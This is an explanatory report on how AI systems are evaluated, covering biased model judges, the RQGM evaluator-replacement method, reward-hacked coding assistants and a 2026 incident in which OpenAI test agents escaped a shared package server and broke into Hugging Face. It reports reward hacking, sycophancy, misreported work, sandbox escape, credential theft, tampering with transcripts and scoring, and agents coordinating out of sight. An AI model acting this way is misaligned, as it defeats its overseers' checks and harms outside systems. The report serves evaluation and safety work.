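*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) reviews studies of bias in language models used as evaluators. These models tend to favor longer answers, answers in a particular position and text they wrote themselves. Their preference for their own text correlates with their ability to recognize it and persists even when that text is worse. When reviewing papers, they lean toward acceptance, favor prestigious authors and sometimes accept convincing but unsound work.

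Models can learn to exploit an evaluator's biases during training. *The Verification Horizon* describes models trained to build web pages using scores from an evaluator that examined screenshots and source code. The models wrote longer and longer code because length raised the score.

A fixed evaluator can also stop providing information. By the end of one run, a fixed reviewer accepted all 75 test papers from Iacob and colleagues' writing agent, so its decisions could no longer distinguish a good writer from a better one.

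### Replacing the evaluator at checkpoints

The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) improves the evaluator during the search. Its name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too. RQGM takes its archive search from the Huxley-Gödel Machine and its editable meta agent from Hyperagents. Each archive entry contains a task agent, such as a paper writer, and an evaluator, such as a paper reviewer, both of which the meta agent can edit.

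```
freeze the current reviewer
while budget remains:
    search until the next checkpoint, scoring writers with the frozen reviewer
    score the frozen reviewer and its challengers on human-labeled papers
    if a challenger scores higher:
        freeze the challenger instead
        erase all scores that depended on the old reviewer
```

The labeled examples stay the same throughout the run. The meta agent never sees the ones used to decide replacements, and another set is held out for the final test.

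A challenger needs more than a lucky streak to win. If an evaluator has judged S examples correctly and F incorrectly, RQGM gives it the score

5th percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

which is a cautious estimate of its accuracy. A challenger that is right on 5 of 5 examples scores about 0.61, while an evaluator that is right on 45 of 50 scores about 0.80. The second evaluator keeps its place despite its five mistakes.

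Replacing the evaluator means scoring old work again, so RQGM makes each interval between checkpoints twice as long as the last, measured in evaluations. This limits total re-scoring to about twice the number of evaluations in the run. Replacing the evaluator at every step could make re-scoring grow with the square of that number.

### Why old and new scores can't be mixed

Suppose that an old reviewer and a stricter new one each judge ten papers by writer A and ten by writer B.

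| | Accepted by old reviewer | Accepted by new reviewer | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 12 of 20 = 60% |
| Writer B | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 11 of 20 = 55% |

The new reviewer scores B higher, but a loop that pools old and new scores would still choose A. Scaling down the old scores would reduce their bias toward A but not remove it. RQGM erases the old scores, so B leads 50% to 30%.

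RQGM keeps the papers, so the new reviewer can score them without the writers having to produce new ones. It also keeps any scores that did not depend on the old reviewer, such as a coding agent's test results. In a control run that kept the old scores, replacing the evaluator barely changed the ranking of the archive, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the rankings before and after.

### Results checked by tests or human labels

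Most of the experiments compared RQGM with a version of Hyperagents that used the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search and kept its evaluators fixed. The table shows the best result from each search, but RQGM often used more compute to reach its best result.

| Task | RQGM | Baseline | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, low reasoning effort | 82.1% | 75.0% | Tests on 28 tasks |
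| Polyglot | 71.7% | 69.9% | Tests on 166 tasks |
| Reviewing papers | 84% | 88% | Human decisions on 100 papers |
| Writing papers | 40.5% | 21.8% | Four AI reviewers |
| Writing proofs | 4.33 of 7 | 3.73 of 7 | Three AI evaluators |

DeepSWE is a benchmark of long programming tasks. RQGM solved 23 of the 28 tasks and the baseline solved 21, but each method's search was run only once. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind both agents, solved 68.8% at low effort with a standard scaffold. RQGM also led the baseline at medium effort (85.7% against 78.6%) and high effort (85.7% against 82.1%), but these scores come from the same 28 tasks.

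It is also unclear how much the improving code reviewer contributed. RQGM had replaced its reviewer only three times by the time it created the winning coding agent. All the reviewers before the last one accepted at least 82% of the patches that failed the tests, so their verdicts gave the search almost no guidance. The last reviewer accepted only 21% of failing patches, but it also accepted only 35% of passing ones, and RQGM introduced it after creating the winning agent. By these figures, about 83% of the patches it accepted were correct, compared with 75% of all the patches it judged.

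Working on both the coder and the reviewer may also have helped because an edit meant for the reviewer could improve the coder too. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of the accepted code edits either changed code that the two roles shared or changed both roles.

On Polyglot, RQGM solved three more tasks than the baseline and used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens to find its best agents. Here a review took much less compute than a test. In an explainer about the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues note that testing a coding agent means running its whole cycle of edits and tool calls, whereas a review takes a single model call by default.

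For proof grading, RQGM's evaluator agreed with human grades better than the baseline's did, and finding it cost a third as much. A separate experiment with another model examined the cause of the better agreement. The full system matched the human grade exactly on 67.3% of 548 proofs, while two versions that never replaced the evaluator guiding the search matched it on 65.7% and 56.0%. Those two versions differ by 9.7 percentage points, and the full system leads the better one by only 1.6, so random variation could explain that lead.

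In a robotics experiment, RQGM made the evaluator's task harder instead of replacing a learned evaluator. It added larger obstacles for a simulated robot that was learning to walk. The experiment ran five searches per method, so its results depend less on one lucky run. In a held-out jumping test, all five RQGM searches produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five when the task stayed the same.

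### Results judged only by other models

No humans graded the agents' papers or proofs. The paper-writing agent started from the title and abstract of a real paper and does not appear to have run any experiments, so any new results it reported were presumably made up. A higher acceptance rate therefore means that AI reviewers found its papers more convincing, not that its research was better.

The four reviewers also disagreed widely.

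| Reviewer | Accuracy on human papers | Human papers accepted | Baseline writer's papers accepted | Best RQGM writer's papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's prompt | 63% | 13% | 1% | 5% |
| Published Hyperagents reviewer | 73% | 25% | 12% | 40% |
| Baseline's reviewer | 88% | 45% | 64% | 86% |
| RQGM's reviewer | 80% | 32% | 10% | 31% |

All four reviewers accepted more papers from the RQGM writer, so its advantage does not depend on the reviewer that evolved with it. But the most accurate reviewer of human papers was also the most lenient toward machine-written ones. It accepted them at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human papers, even though people had accepted half of the human papers in the test. An evaluator that agrees well with people about human work can therefore still judge an agent's work poorly.

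The search for RQGM's best writer used 221.8 million tokens, about five times the baseline's 42.5 million. However, another RQGM writer reached 38.8% after 44.6 million tokens, so the extra computing explains little of the gap.

The proof results show more directly how an agent can adapt to its own evaluator. RQGM's proof evaluator gave full marks to 60% of the best RQGM prover's solutions, while the other two evaluators did so for 40% and 45%. All three gave full marks to 55% of a hand-designed prover's solutions. Without RQGM's evaluator, the RQGM prover's average score falls from 4.33 to 4.03, slightly below the hand-designed prover's 4.08 but still above the baseline's 3.60. With only 20 problems, even the lead over the baseline is uncertain.

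### Reusing accepted papers to make reviewers stricter

To make its paper reviewer less lenient toward machine-written work, RQGM collects the machine-written papers that a reviewer accepted before losing its place. It then rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer's score becomes

Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4

where p₊ is the share of good human papers that it accepts, p₋ the share of bad human papers that it rejects, and r the share of the collected machine-written papers that it rejects.

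A reviewer that accepts 80% of the good human papers, rejects 80% of the bad ones and rejects only 20% of the machine-written ones scores 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.65. Another that accepts 70% of the good human papers, rejects 90% of the bad ones and rejects 80% of the machine-written ones scores 0.35 + 0.225 + 0.20 = 0.775. Both are 80% accurate on human work with equal numbers of good and bad papers, but the second now scores higher. A reviewer that rejects everything scores only 0.5.

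The reviewer that won under this rule was instructed not to be "swayed by fluent writing alone". It accepted 29% to 31% of the RQGM writers' papers, 32% of human papers and only 10% of the baseline writer's papers. Iacob and colleagues treat the similar rates for RQGM and human papers as evidence that the reviewer is equally strict with both. That follows only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody checked.

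The rule also assumes that every accepted machine-written paper should have been rejected. RQGM used the same method for code reviewers on DeepSWE, where tests can check this assumption. Most patches the early reviewers accepted had passed the tests, so the rule rewarded later reviewers for rejecting correct work. This may partly explain why the last reviewer rejected 65% of passing patches.

### Evaluators that gather evidence by acting

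An evaluator can avoid some of these mistakes by trying out the work instead of only reading it. The Qwen Team built such an evaluator for web pages. A language model reads the task and information about the page, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. Software carries them out in a real browser and records the result. Another model then scores the source code and frames from the recording against a checklist.

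The team first tried an evaluator that used a checklist and saw only screenshots and code. It ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Training rewards individual pages, so it needs accurate scores for each one. Models trained with the browser-based evaluator scored higher on test tasks, and their code did not keep getting longer. When the team used this evaluator to select training examples from four attempts at each task, the resulting model scored 84 in a human evaluation, up from 78.

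For whole software projects, Qwen's evaluator inspects the code, writes and runs its own tests, and scores the project against its specification. Early versions often read the code without running it. Some repaired bugs before scoring, or gave reasons to discount failed tests. More detailed instructions reduced these problems, but beyond a certain point, adding rules made most measures worse.

The team compared this evaluator's scores with the projects' original test suites on 104 tasks. With Claude Opus 4.7 as its model, the evaluator picked the best of up to four candidates 70.4% of the time. Projects that it passed, with a score of at least 8, averaged only 0.615 out of 1 on the tests, so a passing score did not mean that a project fully worked.

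This noisy filter was still somewhat useful. A model trained on the 9,139 attempts it selected scored 23.5 on a held-out benchmark, compared with 21.6 for one trained on the same number of randomly chosen attempts. But a model trained on all 19,050 attempts scored 24.8, so the filter mainly saved training time.

An ordinary program is easier to inspect than either Qwen evaluator. *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel et al., 2026) has language models write programs as evaluators for tasks that change files or databases. The models first create examples of correct and incorrect final states, including near-misses, and then write a program that tells the correct states from the incorrect ones. VeriEvolve keeps this program fixed while an agent's workflow evolves.

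On 30 file-management tasks, the programs agreed with the benchmark's own evaluators on all 141 states that the models had invented and on 113 of 122 new states that agents produced. Among the new states, the programs accepted 3 of 75 incorrect ones and rejected 6 of 47 correct ones. The perfect result on the invented states was misleading, probably because Claude wrote both the states and the programs and could have made the same omissions in both.

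One task required placeholder files in eight empty folders, but the program checked only five. An agent passed without adding files to the other three. VeriEvolve compared the agent's folders with those of a stronger agent, found the difference and added the missing checks. It repaired all three programs that had accepted incorrect states in this way.

The original programs were good enough to guide a search. With them, an agent running on GLM-5.2 went from solving 6 of 30 tasks to solving 18, according to the benchmark's own evaluators. The programs accepted 21 of the agent's final states, so one in seven of those acceptances was wrong. Results were weaker on database tasks, where only 15 of 21 had a usable evaluator and agents solved three of those 15.

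VeriEvolve also depends on the benchmark more than its repair process suggests. The models never see the benchmark's evaluators, but those evaluators determine which programs are accurate enough to use, identify the false positives to repair, and confirm that the stronger agent's result is correct. Li and colleagues considered treating any difference from the stronger agent's result as a warning instead. This would have caught all three false positives but also flagged 10 of the 18 correct results.

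In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) also generate evaluator programs, but for a wider range of tasks. Veritas gives the coding agent that writes the program an exact description of the evidence the program will receive. It also supplies a library of rules that tasks often leave unstated, such as asking for confirmation before giving a refund, and nine principles for writing good checks. When the final state and the agent's messages conflict, the verdict follows the state, because an agent can write that it has canceled a booking when the database shows that it hasn't.

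They measured agreement with the official evaluators by Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A missing verdict counted as an error. Veritas scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks, 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.47 on command-line tasks and 0.55 on scientific tasks. The best of seven general-purpose coding agents using the same model scored 0.73, 0.69, 0.39 and 0.47. If half the candidates were correct and the evaluator accepted half, a score of 0.79 would mean about 89% agreement and 0.47 about 73%. When the generated programs worked, they erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions.

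The two lower scores are probably the better guide to new tasks, since the researchers designed Veritas using tasks from the other two benchmarks. The SWE-bench candidates were also artificial, consisting of the correct patch, an empty patch and the correct patch with one of its added lines removed. A search would produce more plausible mistakes. Veritas needs no reference solution to write an evaluator, but the researchers needed official evaluators to measure its accuracy and decide which changes to keep. They first had to check those evaluators, and found defects in some.

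### What fixed labels still limit

RQGM's evaluators improved during its searches, but only in ways that could be confirmed against the labels. Suppose each checkpoint compares reviewers by their exact accuracy on the same 100 labeled papers. Each new reviewer must judge at least one more paper correctly than the reviewer it replaces, so there can be at most 100 replacements. A reviewer that gets all 100 right can never be replaced, even if writers later find a way to exploit it. If some of the human decisions used as labels were wrong, the rule also favors reviewers that reproduce those mistakes.

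The labels also cover only work done before the search. The paper reviewers' labels are all for human-written papers, and the baseline's reviewer shows that accuracy on those is a poor guide to accuracy on machine-written ones. On DeepSWE, the labeled patches came from other models. The reviewers' scores on those patches rose at each of the first three replacements, from 0.03 to 0.22, but the reviewers in use still accepted nearly every failing patch that the search produced.

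In their explainer, Iacob and colleagues propose adding further objectives and keeping the labels mainly as a safeguard against drift. The collected machine-written papers are one such objective, but their labels are assumptions. A safer extension would be to have people judge a sample of the agents' latest work at each checkpoint, especially the work the current evaluator rates highest. Similar refitting to real test results improved Reddy M and Karmakar's weak evaluator. For research papers, though, each new label would take an expert hours or days, so the evaluator could improve only as fast as people could judge the work.

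## Deployed coding assistants: user behaviour and telemetry as evaluators

A company that runs a coding assistant gets human judgments of the assistant's latest work without paying experts. Programmers keep, rewrite, undo or complain about the code it writes, and the software can record each reaction. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains its models on such records. The Qwen Team has done something similar with Alibaba's own engineers.

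### Turning behavior into a score

Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two ways Cursor measures how well its agent performs. The "Keep Rate" is the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after a fixed time. If the agent writes 200 lines and 150 remain, the rate is 75%. For the other measure, a language model reads the user's reply to judge whether they were satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature probably was, while one who pastes in an error message probably was not.

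Cursor also tracks latency, token use and failed tool calls. This operational telemetry shows what the system did, but not whether it served the user well. An agent that edits the wrong file quickly and without errors can still score well on these measures. Operational telemetry was enough to judge Google's scheduling rule because the aim was to save computing capacity. Logs can also reveal unauthorized actions, as they did in the Hugging Face breach.

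In a coding assistant, operational telemetry is most useful for finding faults. Cursor treats every unknown tool error as a bug in its scaffold. For expected errors, such as an attempt to read a missing file, it compares the error rate with the usual rate for that tool and model. Every week an agent searches the logs for new problems and writes them up. Cursor uses other agents to start many of the repairs. Heule and Katz report that one concentrated effort cut unexpected tool errors about tenfold.

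### Accepted suggestions in Cursor Tab

Cursor first trained on user reactions with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

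0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. The real reward also considers the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training method needs outputs from the current model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can collect data for the next update. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

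According to Cursor, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. If the 28% is a relative increase, the new model makes 790 and users accept about 303. In this example, users get about as many useful suggestions as before and about 30% fewer unwanted ones.

### Composer's five-hour training cycle

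Composer is Cursor's model for longer tasks that involve reading files, running commands and editing code. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments, which reproduce a computer much better than the person using it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor adds training on real use. All the results are the company's own, and the account does not give the full reward formula or any sample sizes or margins of error.

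In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version of its model, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new version on several sets of tests and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

*How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Naman Jain, 2026) explains that the tasks in CursorBench, one of the test sets, come from real sessions by Cursor's engineers. Cursor traces committed code (code saved to a project's history) back to the request that produced it to get both a task and a known solution. The requests are short and allow many solutions, so agents score the answers. Because these learned evaluators can approve work that developers find worse in practice, Cursor also runs A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time.

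For Composer 1.5, Cursor reports these changes from A/B testing:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied reply | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The latency figure measures speed, and only the other two relate to user satisfaction. Those two are probably close to what the training rewarded, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent correctness check would be.

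Composer learned to exploit the reward in two ways, one of which was to make invalid tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained one, so these calls were never penalized. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, a genuine attempt usually received a negative reward. Training therefore made genuine attempts less likely and invalid calls more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

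In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it never wrote. A zero reward for doing nothing keeps poor suggestions off the screen in Tab, but it let Composer avoid work without penalty, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward.

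Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than on a benchmark, because users want their work done. That holds only if the reward reflects what users want, and in both cases it did not. Cursor caught the second exploit by monitoring how often Composer edited code, so user feedback alone was apparently not enough to reveal it.

### Qwen's training on conversations

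Most users never give an explicit score, so in *The Verification Horizon* the Qwen Team extracts feedback from users' replies to a coding assistant. The data come from senior engineers at the company who used the assistant in their daily work. A Qwen-Plus model reads each conversation and labels each of the assistant's responses as positive, negative or neutral, based on the user's reply. Approving a plan counts as positive, and rephrasing the same request counts as negative. The model must cite the user's words as evidence and choose neutral when in doubt. It also records whether a complaint was fair, since a user may reject work that followed the instructions exactly.

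The dataset has 125,528 conversations and 535,737 labeled rounds. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the labels are neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Users tend to complain when something goes wrong but otherwise carry on without comment. In failed conversations, 60.8% of rounds were negative, compared with 7.6% in successful ones. The team takes this as a sign that the labels are sound, but the same pipeline also judged which conversations had failed, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

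The simplest way to use this data is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate every response, good or bad. Rejected responses can still contain plenty of competent code, and ignoring them lowered the average score on three SWE-bench benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%. Giving them 80% of the normal weight raised the average to 44.4%.

The team's main method, Span-KTO, instead makes approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. For a response y to a request x, it calculates

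r = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training. So r is positive if training has made the response more likely. Leaving out constant weights, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

- −σ(β(r − z)) for an approved response
- −σ(−β(r − z)) for a rejected response

where z is a running average of r, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Because σ flattens at both ends, the pressure on a response fades once its probability has changed a lot. The model still learns to imitate neutral responses in the ordinary way.

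On Aone-bench, a private software-engineering benchmark, the model trained with Span-KTO scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for plain fine-tuning, a reported gain of 13.3 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 54.2% to 59.8%. These gains on coding tasks are good evidence that the feedback contains useful information beyond the users' approval.

The 13.3-point gain is over a model that had also learned to imitate rejected work, not over the model before training, so some of it may come from avoiding the damage done by that imitation. The comparison used the best saved version from each method, and the benchmark is private, so outsiders can't rerun it. The experiment used an existing set of conversations, so it doesn't show what would happen if the model kept adapting to its users' reactions, as Composer does.

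### Approval without correctness

Users may approve of failed work if they don't notice the failure. Suppose that assistant A completes 80% of its tasks and admits its failures, while assistant B completes 70% and always claims success. If users approve whenever they believe a task was completed, and they miss 70% of B's false claims, they approve of 91% of B's work (70% + 0.7 × 30%) and 80% of A's. A loop that rewards approval would favor B, even though B completes fewer tasks. Coding agents do misreport their work in practice. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) studied 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to or corrected an agent's behavior, and 22.6% involved an agent misreporting its own work.

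Code that users keep can also be worse than code they change. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to share them. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote over 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of the agent's code survived into the final version, compared with 55.9% when people and agents wrote the code together. But the vibe-coded work introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line, according to an automated scanner. A higher Keep Rate may only mean that users checked less.

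A similar problem affected ChatGPT in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the main reward that had kept this behavior in check. Some expert testers felt that the model seemed slightly off, but the A/B tests looked good and OpenAI released the update. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how this can happen. If people prefer answers that agree with their premises, an evaluator trained on those preferences learns to reward agreement, and training a model with that evaluator can make it agree more at the expense of accuracy.

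### Missing and delayed feedback

A developer who silently rejects an answer or repairs the code by hand leaves no complaint in the conversation. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.3% of their episodes. The editor may record that a user deleted code, but not whether the code was wrong or the user had just changed plans. Users who give up may also disappear from the data, which makes the remaining feedback look better. Baumann and colleagues calculate that their average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 65.9 out of 100 if unrecorded, abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions and were counted as zero.

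Some feedback arrives too late. Users usually respond to Cursor's Composer within an hour, but a security flaw may take months to surface. At one release every five hours, a fault that appears after a week belongs to a version about 33 releases old. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result. Longer tasks will also make it harder to tell which step caused a failure. Cursor has since added targeted textual feedback to the training of Composer 2.5 to help with this problem.

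Changes in who uses an assistant can look like changes in its quality. At the survival rates above, if vibe coding grew from 20% to 50% of all agent-written code, the average would rise from 57.7% to about 60.5% even though the agent hadn't changed. Such a shift is realistic, since Baumann and colleagues saw vibe coding grow from under 20% of sessions to over 50% within eight months. An A/B test avoids this error because both versions serve the same mix of users, but its result may not apply to later users with different habits.

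Privacy limits the data further. Conversations can contain passwords, customer records and a company's unpublished code, and a model trained on them might reproduce some of it. A developer can ask for consent, remove sensitive details and delete the logs after a short time. But organizations with the most sensitive code are probably the least likely to consent, so their needs will have less influence on the next version. Deleting the logs also makes it harder to investigate faults discovered later.

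### How many observations an A/B test needs

Small improvements take a surprising amount of data to detect. Suppose that an assistant succeeds half the time and a developer wants to detect a change of half a percentage point. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. The approximate number of observations for each version is

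n = 16p(1 − p)/δ²

where p is the success rate and δ is the change. Here that gives 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.005² = 160,000 for each version, or 320,000 in all. Detecting a change half as large would take four times as many.

Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so it receives 320,000 in just over a minute. A company whose engineers run 5,000 sessions a day would need 64 days to collect 320,000 sessions.

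The formula also assumes that sessions are independent, but repeated sessions by the same person are not. If each user contributes m sessions and results from the same user have a correlation of c, the required number of sessions is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)c. With 20 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.1, the test needs 2.9 times as many, or 464,000 sessions per version.

### Staged release and rollback

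In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users, checks the results, and then either expands access or rolls back to the previous version. Suppose an assistant has a million sessions a day and the new version handles 1% of them. One day provides 10,000 sessions, which is enough to detect a change of about two percentage points in a 50% success rate when compared with an equally large group. Detecting a half-point change takes 16 days. A small first stage therefore catches serious faults quickly, but a developer who releases a new version every five hours can't wait long enough to detect subtle ones.

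OpenAI took two days to release its GPT-4o update to everyone. Two days later the update's sycophancy was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. The full rollback began the next day and took about 24 hours. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have revealed the problem, since the users in the early test had liked the new version. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good.

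Rollback restores the old model but can't undo what the new one did. Tang and colleagues describe agents that ran destructive commands without permission, including changes to cloud systems that put users' data at risk. Suppose such a command occurs in 1 of every 10,000 sessions and a new version doubles the rate. By the same formula, with p as the average of the two rates, detecting this takes about 240,000 sessions per version. The new version would cause about 48 incidents before the test could confirm the danger, compared with about 24 for the old one over the same number of sessions.

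For harm this serious, a developer has to either stop after the first few incidents, before the statistics are conclusive, or test for the behavior before release. In a sandbox, an agent can delete a database without doing real damage, as long as it can't get out.

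## The Hugging Face breach: an evaluation whose sandbox failed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and most seem to have been looking for information about how the test would score them.

### What a sandbox has to protect

A sandbox has to protect the evaluator as well as the outside world, since a candidate that can change its own score doesn't need to do the task. The Darwin Gödel Machine's sandbox did not prevent this, because the agent could edit the code containing the markers that the evaluator relied on. Hidden answers need protection for the same reason. The sandbox also has to protect credentials, such as passwords and access keys, because a candidate that steals them can gain access to other systems. It has to keep runs separate too, because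 a score means little if the candidate got help from many others.

| Safeguard | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Scoring in a separate process outside the sandbox | Candidates changing their scores |
| Keeping tests and answers out of reach during the run | Copying answers or fitting the work to the tests |
| Allowing network access only to approved destinations | Attacks on outside systems and downloads of solutions |
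| Limits on time and computing | Runs that never end, and long searches for a way out |
| Giving each run only the permissions its task needs | One stolen credential opening many systems |
| Deleting the environment after each run | Leftover files or access helping later candidates |

Most useful tasks require some exceptions to a sandbox's isolation. A programming agent has to install software, for instance, so the sandbox has to let it reach a source of software packages. If many runs share that source, it can connect agents that the sandbox was meant to separate.

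### The ExploitGym evaluation

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular security flaw in a program to obtain a "flag", secret data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model to decide what safeguards the model needs. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

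The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package server that many runs shared. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that roughly 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, while OpenAI reports that no model has ever produced a correct answer for 198 tasks, or 22%. Both figures could be right, because an agent may get a flag without using the intended flaw. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task.

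### From the first messages to the breach

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR published an independent investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and the other two at METR. Together the reports give this sequence:

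| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the package server asking for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents working on ExploitGym gain administrator access to the server |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the evaluation, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
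| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the server. Responders discover the break-in and rebuild the server |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, until Hugging Face locks them out |
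| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads responders to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and makes a public announcement |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. They assigned one another work, reserved shared tools and eventually signed some messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

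A simple calculation shows how much communication can weaken a sandbox. Suppose that a sandbox has two barriers, and each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking through either one. If the agents can't communicate, one agent has to break through both barriers by itself. The chance that any of them succeeds is about

20,000 × (1/10,000)² = 0.02%

If they share their discoveries, one agent can open the first barrier for everyone and another can open the second. The chance that at least one agent breaks a given barrier is

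1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%

so the chance that both barriers fail is about 75%. Real barriers and agents are not this uniform or independent, but the example shows why a sandbox that is safe for one agent may not be safe for thousands.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why the agents stopped.

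### Why the agents wanted to understand the evaluator

Within four hours, the agents had already developed a cheat that worked for every task, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). It let them calculate the correct flag without attacking the program.

However, the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the evaluator would also check their transcripts, the records of what they had done, and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. OpenAI's version did not check transcripts, so submitting a calculated flag would have been enough.

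The agents spent days trying to get around the check they imagined. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter their transcripts and tamper with the scoring process. Some gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. For example, a few arranged for information about the evaluator to reach the message board after they submitted their answers and stopped running.

Hugging Face looked like another possible source of information because it might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each one's reason or reasons for joining.

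| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the evaluator or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were attacking | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

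Learning about the evaluator was the main reason for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records was the main reason for about 30.

Some other accounts give a different motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI similarly reported in August that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The explanation by Wijk and colleagues fits the circumstances better, since many of the agents were confident that their tasks had no solution. But the two motives overlap, because a record of an earlier run could contain both a solution and clues about the evaluator.

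Better protection for the answers would not have prevented the attack if the agents wanted to understand the evaluator. Telling them exactly how it worked might have, but they could then have calculated flags and quietly submitted them, and OpenAI might have mistaken the results for hacking ability. Removing the impossible tasks would have at least partly addressed both problems.

### What the logs establish

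The evidence about what the agents did is strong. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face also identified stolen credentials that OpenAI later found in its agents' files. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. From this, they estimate that their roughly 1,300 transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

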